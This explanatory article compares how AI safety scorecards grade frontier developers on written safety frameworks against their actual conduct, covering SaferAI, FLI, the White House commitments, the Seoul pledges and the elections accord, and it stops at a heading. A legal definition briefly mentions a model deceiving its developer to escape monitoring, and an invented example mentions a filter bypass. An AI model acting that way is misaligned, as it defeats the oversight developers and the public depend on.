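# Grading AI developers on stated safety policies versus observed conduct

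## What AI developer scorecards are and what they can count

An AI developer scorecard is a published comparison that scores or grades AI companies on safety. Most scorecards focus on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The graders are outsiders who work mainly from what companies have made public, and they can grade a company whether or not it cooperates.

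Such a grade can rest on what a company has written or on what it has done, and the two can differ. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026, ranked Anthropic first of nine companies. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic and three of its rivals for weakening or withdrawing a promise to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse that change. These judgements are compatible, because a company can do better than its competitors and still fall short of its own earlier promises. But the final grade, a C+, doesn't show how much of it Anthropic earned through its documents and how much through its behaviour.

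### Who publishes scorecards and who uses them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its index, now in its fourth edition, relies on a panel of outside experts. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns.

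SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, grades only the documents in which companies set out their safety policies. In its latest assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, to write its document.

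AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, covered a wider range of company behaviour until its last update in September 2025. When he announced a rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 37% would mean, a question that applies to any scorecard. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, checks whether companies keep their public commitments. Stanford researchers have also scored companies on transparency since October 2023, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions an April 2026 assessment of developers' risk management from the University of California, Berkeley.

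These projects borrow from one another. FLI takes its indicators for companies' safety documents from SaferAI and part of its record of safety research from AI Lab Watch, though its own reviewers assign the grades. Agreement between two scorecards may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks.

Stelling and colleagues expect regulators to use such ratings to check company policies against legal requirements, and investors to use them to estimate their exposure to AI risk. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can look for liabilities they might inherit, and campaigners can look for gaps that need regulation. The companies themselves also pay some attention. For each index, FLI sends them a survey about their safety practices, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that this survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Tegmark has an interest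 in saying so, but five of the nine companies did complete the survey for the 2026 edition.

### The terms graders use

A safety framework is a company's published document saying how it will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation that first proposed such policies, counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

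Most frameworks contain if-then commitments, which are promises to take a named safety step if a model reaches a named level of capability or risk. In the version of Meta's framework that METR quoted, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its "critical" risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. The trigger is the event that makes the commitment due. One of OpenAI's triggers is the finding that a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, at which point OpenAI has promised to hold the model back until its safeguards are good enough.

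A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. In the card for its 2024 models o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI rated them a medium risk because they could help experts plan how to produce a known biological threat.

Adherence means that a developer does what its own policy says. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI as failing to do this, because it released its Grok 4 model without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

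An incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or could have caused, serious harm. The definition covers the deaths behind recent lawsuits against OpenAI and Google, in which plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged users' self-harm. Graders often have to decide how to treat such a case before a court has ruled on the chatbot's role.

### Promise, practice and outcome

Graders can score a company's promises, its practices or the outcomes. Promises are what the company has said it will do. Practices are the tests it runs, the documents it releases and the safeguards it turns on. Outcomes are whether the safeguards worked and whether anyone was harmed.

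An invented company, Calder, shows how much these can differ. Calder says in its framework that it will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and that it will sell a model that scores above a certain threshold only with a filter that blocks such requests. In March, Calder releases a model that scores above the threshold, although the filter is not ready. It adds the filter five weeks later, and nobody misuses the model in the meantime. In October, Calder releases another model that scores above the threshold, with the filter running from the first day. Within a week, a user finds a wording that gets past the filter and posts the model's answers online.

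Someone who grades Calder's stated policy will give it the same mark in March and October, because the document has not changed. Someone who grades its practice will mark it down in March and up in October, and someone who grades the outcome will do the reverse. None of these graders has made a mistake, but averaging their marks would hide the differences between Calder's policy, practice and outcomes.

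Outcomes are the hardest to attribute to the developer because they depend on luck, on how hard attackers try, and on what customers do with a model. Mistral, which finished last in FLI's 2026 index, complained to Axios that the index penalises companies with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It said that businesses using its models choose their own safety controls. A developer should still think about what it releases, but harm from a downloaded model results partly from other people's choices.

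The Future of Life Institute's index partly separates the three kinds of evidence. It has one domain for published frameworks, another for "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", and another for demonstrated outcomes. But much of the evidence in the outcomes domain consists of scores on standard safety tests. The institute concedes that these scores probably understate real harm, some of which is difficult to measure or attribute to one company.

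### Promises that are now law

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. Three US states have since passed laws that require the largest developers to have one and follow it. All three laws apply these duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each law lists ten subjects that a framework has to cover, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its own models, but the company decides what to say about them.

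California's law, SB 53, came first and has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. When it launches a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, which it can do in a system card. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to comply with its own framework, so adherence is a legal duty, at least on paper. Vaguely worded promises are hard to break, however, and Stelling and colleagues caution that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

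New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers less time to report an incident than California's law does and sets a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations.

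Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to examine whether the developer has complied. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, payment may not depend on the result, and the auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

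The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code of Practice is an optional way to show compliance. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers whose models carry what the act calls systemic risk. Companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office their framework and, before each launch, a report on the model's risks. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents include two days for a grave disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm BCLP. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the Code also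 calls for independent outside evaluators to test models, but testing a model is different from auditing a company's compliance.

| | Publish a framework | Follow it | Report incidents | Independent audit | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Within 15 days | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Within 72 hours | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Within 72 hours | Every year | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
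| EU Code of Practice (optional) | To the AI Office | Yes, for signatories | Deadline depends on the harm | No, but outside evaluators test models | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

These laws will help graders less than one might expect. The states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly, as harm from a catastrophe, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury. Companies' incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in California and New York, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence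 Safety Measures Act* contains a similar exemption. The public will get yearly summaries without company names, so graders will be able to learn that an incident happened but not which company it involved. The Illinois audits look more promising because they should give graders regular evidence about adherence from someone who has seen the inside of the company, provided that the redactions leave enough detail.

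### The case for text and the case for conduct

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything companies had published, including system cards and research papers. It later rated frameworks alone. Stelling and colleagues explain that some companies publish far more than others, which could favour big companies in a broad assessment, and that system cards vary in depth even within one company. A research paper may also describe something the company did once and then dropped. For example, Anthropic wrote about open-ended testing for unknown dangers in 2022, but if its current framework does not mention the practice, graders would have to decide whether it still deserves credit. A framework is at least a formal statement of what the company intends to keep doing, and graders can check every company's framework against the same list.

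A written policy can also be graded before anything goes wrong. Some of the harms that frameworks address, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, could be irreversible, so a scorecard based only on harms that had already happened would be useless as a warning. Written thresholds make backsliding visible too. FLI's reviewers could fault Anthropic for retreating from its pause promise only because Anthropic had put the promise in writing.

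The argument for grading conduct starts from how easy it is to make promises. A company gives up very little by writing that a launch will wait for safety tests, but actually delaying the launch loses it money and perhaps its lead. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers pointed to a "persistent gap" between companies' published frameworks and their actual safety practices. The following edition found that reassuring public statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial behaviour or positions on legislation, and it called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". SaferAI does not really dispute this. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overrate a company with detailed commitments and poor follow-through, and underrate one that does careful work but writes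 little about it.

Outsiders can see only part of what AI developers do. Anyone can check a launch date or whether a system card is missing, but most of what happens before a launch is not public, and graders learn about it largely from the companies. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. It also cannot easily distinguish a company that does little from one that does a good deal and says nothing about it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its 2026 survey, so it has less evidence on those four. Journalists and whistleblowers fill some of the gaps, but they scrutinize some companies more than others.

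Evidence about conduct also arrives late. A grader can compare a safety framework with those of other companies on the day it is published, but has to wait for a launch to see whether the company follows it. The wait may be much longer for the most serious promises. If a company has pledged to stop development at a certain threshold, graders can't check whether it keeps that pledge until one of its models reaches the threshold.

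## Grades based on the wording of safety frameworks

A grader can assess a safety framework before a launch by checking its text against a list of things a good framework should contain. Researchers were already doing something similar in 2023, when only Anthropic had published such a document. On 27 October that year, ahead of its AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 practices for frontier developers, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the government's practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, written for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge.

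Fifteen scorers gave each company 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 point for a "maybe" and none for a failure. They turned the total into a percentage of the maximum 84 points. Anthropic got 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

This rapid review had some clear weaknesses. It weighted every practice equally. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected the government had worded too broadly. Anthropic lost most of its marks on data audits, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about user data, so its low mark there may reflect how it read the question more than how it handles training data.

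*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grades from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make the criteria concrete. SaferAI graded in much finer detail, giving a percentage for each of its 65 criteria.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

In their December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues sorted SaferAI's criteria into four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds and describes dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements it would use to tell that a model is nearing that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and security, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total.

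Each criterion comes with a short checklist. A scorer looks for passages in the framework that satisfy it and picks one of seven marks: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A company that never mentions the subject gets 0%, a bare mention gets 10%, and a decent treatment with important gaps gets 50%. Firm language such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary language such as "we may consider". On some criteria, a company can also get full marks in another way, such as having outsiders run rigorous tests instead of running them itself.

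The researchers then averaged the scores, weighting each criterion by how important they thought it was. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another for the remaining dimensions, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Grading twelve companies required 780 judgements, and the researchers published their reasoning for each, along with any relevant quotations.

### One criterion for Meta and Google DeepMind

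One criterion is whether a company has described the most risk it is willing to accept for each kind of danger. The description can be a scenario and doesn't need to include numbers.

Meta's framework lists catastrophic outcomes that the company wants to prevent, grouped by type of danger, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Meta scored 75%, the highest mark of the twelve. Google DeepMind wrote that its thresholds correspond to "heightened risk of severe harm", but it did not define these terms. It also declined to set an acceptable level for misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend, because its thresholds for that risk were still exploratory. Google DeepMind scored 10%.

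These marks are then averaged with marks on two stricter criteria, which are whether the company has attached probabilities to the outcomes and whether it has set a fully numerical limit. Meta got 10% and 0% on these, and Google DeepMind got 0% on both. Averaging all three marks gives Meta 28% and Google DeepMind 3% for defining a risk tolerance. A score for how the company arrived at its tolerance has a quarter as much weight, and neither company did well on it. Together, the two scores give Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 4% for setting a risk tolerance, which makes up 35% of the risk analysis dimension.

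The original criterion therefore carries about 2.3% of the total weight (0.25 × 0.35 × 0.80 × 0.33), and the 65-point gap between the companies amounts to about 1.5 points in the overall score. Meta scored 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, so a more generous reading of Google DeepMind's passage might have reversed their order. A difference of a point or two between companies ranked next to each other means very little, although one or two judgements could not explain the gap between the top and bottom companies.

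### What the twelve companies scored

Stelling and colleagues reported these scores:

| Company | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
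| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best of all peers | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row combines the highest mark that any company earned on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

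That finding is more telling than the low scores. SaferAI's standard is deliberately aspirational, so a company could dismiss a score of 20% by calling the standard unrealistic. A commitment that a competitor has already published is harder to dismiss. But the competitor may not carry it out, and a practice that suits one company may not suit another.

The gap between the median and the best is widest in governance. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies would not have to invent them. In risk analysis, combining the best wording from all twelve companies yields only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet.

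### How SaferAI's ratings have changed

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, scored six companies out of 5. In *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, SaferAI said that only a score above 4 counted as strong and that every company was still far from reaching it. According to a TIME article, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, Anthropic scored highest and xAI scored lowest, with 0.

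By July 2025, SaferAI had moved to a percentage scale and was reviewing only the companies' frameworks, as Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The number of companies had doubled to twelve. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI took the first two places, and they kept them in the December study.

The old and new scales are not comparable, but xAI's move from 0 to 16% illustrates how the newer method grades published text. xAI released a draft framework in February 2025 and a final one in August, so the scorers had a document to grade. The company still scored only 5% for risk treatment because it wrote almost nothing about how it protects its models from theft.

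Companies also revise their frameworks, so a score can quickly go out of date. Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, after the assessment closed, the company released version 3, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

The Future of Life Institute gave newer grades for safety frameworks in its July 2026 index: B- for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind and C- for Meta. This part of the index borrows from SaferAI, but its reviewers, unlike SaferAI, put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. The difference may come partly from revised documents and partly from judgement.

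### What a grader can learn from the wording

Coverage, meaning which dangers a company monitors, is the easiest thing to read from a framework. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four kinds of danger, typically cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control over an AI system, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most companies do not explain why they leave out the others. None commits to a real process for discovering dangers that are not already on its list, and the highest score for this was 10%. OpenAI made such a commitment in the first version of its framework but later removed it.

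A grader can also check how precise a company has been. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement if it delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. People could still argue about what counts as a generation, but they would know what to measure. Many other thresholds consist of phrases such as "meaningful uplift", with no indication of how much help would be meaningful. No company has set a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a filter.

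A framework's wording may also show who makes the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils that would be involved, but version 3.0 replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function", which gives outsiders little help in finding out who approved a risky launch.

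A text score is a poor guide to whether any of these arrangements work. SaferAI's scorers check whether a company has described a process, but they cannot check whether the process is well designed. A company can score well for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit by people who lack the expertise. Anthropic got 100% for saying how often it would test its models, because it specified the interval in both time and computing power used for training. The scorers did not check whether Anthropic kept to that schedule.

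### Why precise promises matter to someone grading conduct

Vague promises also make conduct hard to grade. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the commitments in current frameworks are often too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company has kept them. Naver has promised to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold, so four months without a test would break its promise. Google DeepMind also had a fixed schedule but later replaced it with "regular" evaluations, and it is hard to say how long a gap would break that promise.

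Something similar happened at xAI, with higher stakes. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which, according to Stelling and colleagues, exceeded the thresholds for cyber capabilities in xAI's draft framework. The following month, xAI published its final framework without the draft's specific capability thresholds. The draft was not yet binding, so xAI did not strictly break a promise. But if xAI had kept the thresholds, graders could have named the one Grok 4 had passed and asked what the company had done about it. xAI also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases to a statement that it "may" do so.

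A company can improve its record of keeping promises by loosening one shortly before it would have to keep it. One week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relaxed its security standard's requirements for protecting against insiders, and that standard applied to Opus 4. A grader who checks Anthropic's conduct only against the new text might find no problem. To notice the change, the grader has to compare the old and new versions.

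Some promises also depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat, so a grader would need to know what other companies' models can do to judge whether Meta had crossed it. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That may be true, but relative promises are much harder to check, and if one company lowers its standards, others can lower theirs without breaking their promises.

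### Is writing too cheap to grade?

One argument for scoring text is that other people can repeat it. Anyone can look up the passage behind one of SaferAI's marks and dispute the mark, which they cannot do when a grader relies on confidential interviews or a general impression of a company. This does not make the marks objective. Stelling and colleagues reviewed their scores until few disagreements remained, so their final table's consistency does not show that another team would have reached the same result.

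Text scoring is also useful to lawmakers, who can act on it before anyone has been hurt. SaferAI's scores show that companies are fairly willing to describe how they decide whether to launch, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for this. However, seven scored zero for internal audit, and all twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Lawmakers who want those things will probably have to ask for them explicitly.

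The usual objection is that promises are easy to write, and public scoring may even encourage empty ones by rewarding the text. The study contains some evidence for this. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capabilities. These companies may have good practices that the leaders should copy, but they may also find it easier to write ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them. G42, for example, got 90% for committing to annual external audits and finished ahead of Google DeepMind overall. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which suggests that a company can gain marks by taking advice from people who know the criteria well.

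If precise promises carried no risk, though, more companies would probably make them. The median company could triple its score by borrowing its competitors' best wording, but no company has come close to doing so, and some have removed precise wording. A company that commits to a number or a date gives critics something to hold against it, and under California's law it may also risk a fine. This evidence isn't conclusive, since some companies may write vague frameworks simply because they don't care about the score. But it suggests that the objection applies mainly to vague promises, which SaferAI already marks down.

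A harder case is a company that withdraws a promise because it no longer expects to keep it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines the policy from which Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitment. The analysis concludes that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice, but it raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Someone grading only the text would have to lower Anthropic's mark for the missing commitment, even if the new document is a more accurate guide to what the company will do.

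## Checks on whether companies kept their public pledges

Most promises in a safety framework apply only if a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk. AI companies have also made pledges that took effect immediately or on a fixed date, which outsiders can check before any model reaches that level. Outsiders have checked four sets of these pledges: the commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, the promise at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, a 2024 accord on elections, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general.

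A pledge with a date is easier to check, but the graders still had to decide what counted as keeping it and how much to trust the company's own statements.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Another eight companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House said the companies had "chosen to undertake immediately" what they promised, so checks on compliance did not have to wait for a deadline.

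Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company got a point only if its published documents gave enough evidence that it met the indicator.

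Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and all four researchers discussed the rest until they settled on a score. Two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, so the scores depend a fair amount on judgement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

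For indicators about a particular model, the researchers assessed each company's flagship model as of 31 December 2024. They used only information they had gathered by that date, so the scores reflect what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. By then, Apple had had about five months to act on its commitments, and every other company had had at least fifteen.

OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%. The average was about 52%, but it varied widely between commitments:

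| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
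| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

The paper's text lists eleven of the sixteen companies as scoring zero for protecting model weights. Palantir is among them, but the paper's detailed table gives it full marks. Counting Palantir's points would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. The text also puts Microsoft level with OpenAI at 83%, but the table has Microsoft at 73%. These discrepancies don't change the general picture, but they are a reason not to read much into small gaps between companies.

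The six highest scorers were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, against 39% for the other ten. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted forum membership as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators. But two points out of 30 are worth only about 7 percentage points, so most of the gap must have other causes. The forum's members may do more than the other companies or just publish more.

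### What a zero can mean

A zero in this study means the researchers did not find adequate public evidence. A company that guards its weights carefully but says nothing publicly about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, the study's main limitation. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

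The problem is worst for security, where a company may have good reasons for saying little. The researchers respond that at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. That is a fair argument for more disclosure, but a grader still can't tell from it whether the silent companies protect their weights. Some companies may also have scored zero because the pledge fit them poorly, since the White House asked even companies that mostly do not develop models to protect model weights.

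Even companies that disclosed something could lose a point over a missing detail. Adobe red-teams its image generator, Firefly, internally, but it was unclear which risks the tests covered, so the researchers gave Adobe no point.

The points also depend on wording. Anthropic earned its point for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme. It got no point for limiting access to weights, because the same policy discusses tools for managing access without specifying that they restrict access to the weights. In both cases, the researchers relied on a company's description of itself, much as SaferAI's scorers do, but they looked for things the company already does, while SaferAI also credits plans.

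Some of the study's evidence is stronger than this. Anyone can read a company's published test results or look up the terms of its reward scheme for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic earned a point for sharing information with the government because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models, and the institute could confirm this. The researchers also rejected some of the companies' own claims. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence of sharing beyond public disclosure.

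The researchers did not use press reports, leaks or outside analysis. They reasoned that this made the comparison fairer, since each company controlled its own score by deciding what to publish, but it also excluded most of the evidence that could contradict a company's account. They gave credit for good steps even when they knew of contrary behaviour. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose this approach to treat every company alike, but as a result a point shows only that a company did something in the spirit of the pledge.

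Nine companies also received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they did not make models that produce either. The four indicators for this are worth 13 percentage points. Leaving them out lowers Anthropic's score only slightly, from the 80% in the paper's table to 77% (20 points out of 26). A company with few other points gains much more from them.

A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. All sixteen companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have an obvious commercial reason to do anyway. They also got a point for joining a forum on safety practices, because all of them belonged to a consortium the US government had set up. To find out whether a pledge made a difference, a grader would need to know what the company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a report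 on this about six months after making a commitment.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France, which made the deadline 10 February 2025. The Midas Project graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker.

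Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies, including xAI, Meta and Mistral, had failed to publicly fulfil every part of the commitment. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

Meta's presence on this list shows that the tracker measured more than whether companies published on time. Meta had published a framework shortly before the deadline, but promised security protections only as far as they were "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google's framework at the time left open that Google might follow its protocols only if other companies adopted similar ones. Both companies would pass a check of publication dates but might fail a check of whether they had bound themselves to anything.

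xAI is harder to classify. It published a draft on time, in February 2025, but the draft was not binding, and the final version came about six months late. The Midas Project was right to count xAI among the companies that fell short, because the purpose of the pledge was for companies to have a policy they would follow, and xAI had only a draft by the deadline.

The delay mattered because xAI launched Grok 4 between the two versions, without the binding framework it should have had by then. A grader who checked only whether xAI had a framework by the end of 2025 would miss this gap and record the promise as kept.

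At least eight of the twenty eventual signatories still had not published a framework ten months after the deadline, according to METR's count.

This pledge is also hard to classify as either stated policy or conduct. Publishing a framework on time is conduct, but the framework itself is a set of further promises. A good mark on the Seoul tracker is evidence that a company can deliver a document it has promised, which is a fairly low standard, but little evidence of whether the company will do what the document says.

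### The elections accord

At a security conference in Munich in February 2024, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord on deceptive AI-generated content in elections. They made eight commitments, which included detecting such content, responding to it, publishing their policies and educating the public.

The Brennan Center, a nonprofit law and policy institute, checked on the companies a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The evidence came from three occasions when the companies could report their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information. Fewer than half sent an update for the website, and twelve answered the Brennan Center.

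The highest rating was "commitment met per self-report", meaning that the Brennan Center accepted the company's claims without checking them. A company earned this rating if it described specific actions that covered the whole commitment. It got a partial rating if it described some relevant action but gave too little detail, and a failing one if it reported nothing. The Brennan Center used "not applicable" for commitments that were irrelevant to a company's products. For instance, Arm, which designs processors, did not need a policy on deceptive posts.

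Two of Google's answers show that ratings under this method can depend on how much a company writes. The appendix explaining the ratings in the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) counts Google's reply to Warner as meeting the commitment to educate the public. In that reply, Google described election information panels, a €25 million investment in media literacy and support for a fact-checking fund. In its update for the accord's website, Google wrote only that it supported media literacy efforts, and the Brennan Center rated that answer as partial.

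The Brennan Center kept each company's best rating for each commitment across all three occasions. This is generous, and it makes sense if the aim is to find out what companies did. However, companies with more staff to answer letters had more chances to score well.

Failing ratings are ambiguous too. According to the Brennan Center, 65.5% of them went to companies that had not filed a report, and the rest to companies whose reports skipped a commitment. Anthropic's reply to Warner, for example, covered seven of the eight commitments but left out public education, so Anthropic got a failing rating for that one. It may have done nothing on public education, or it may have forgotten to mention it. But transparency was itself one of the eight commitments, so a company that stayed silent had at least broken that one.

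Self-reports can also include old work. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, which was supposed to cover February to September 2024, Adobe first listed its role as co-founder of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry coalition that already existed in 2023. Membership of the coalition is weak evidence that a company did anything because of the accord. When Stability AI also offered its membership as evidence, the Brennan Center noted that the company gave no details of any concrete contribution.

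The Brennan Center recommends that signatories to future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, with outside experts supervising the auditors. Without audits like these, outsiders can judge how complete a company's account is but not whether it is true.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

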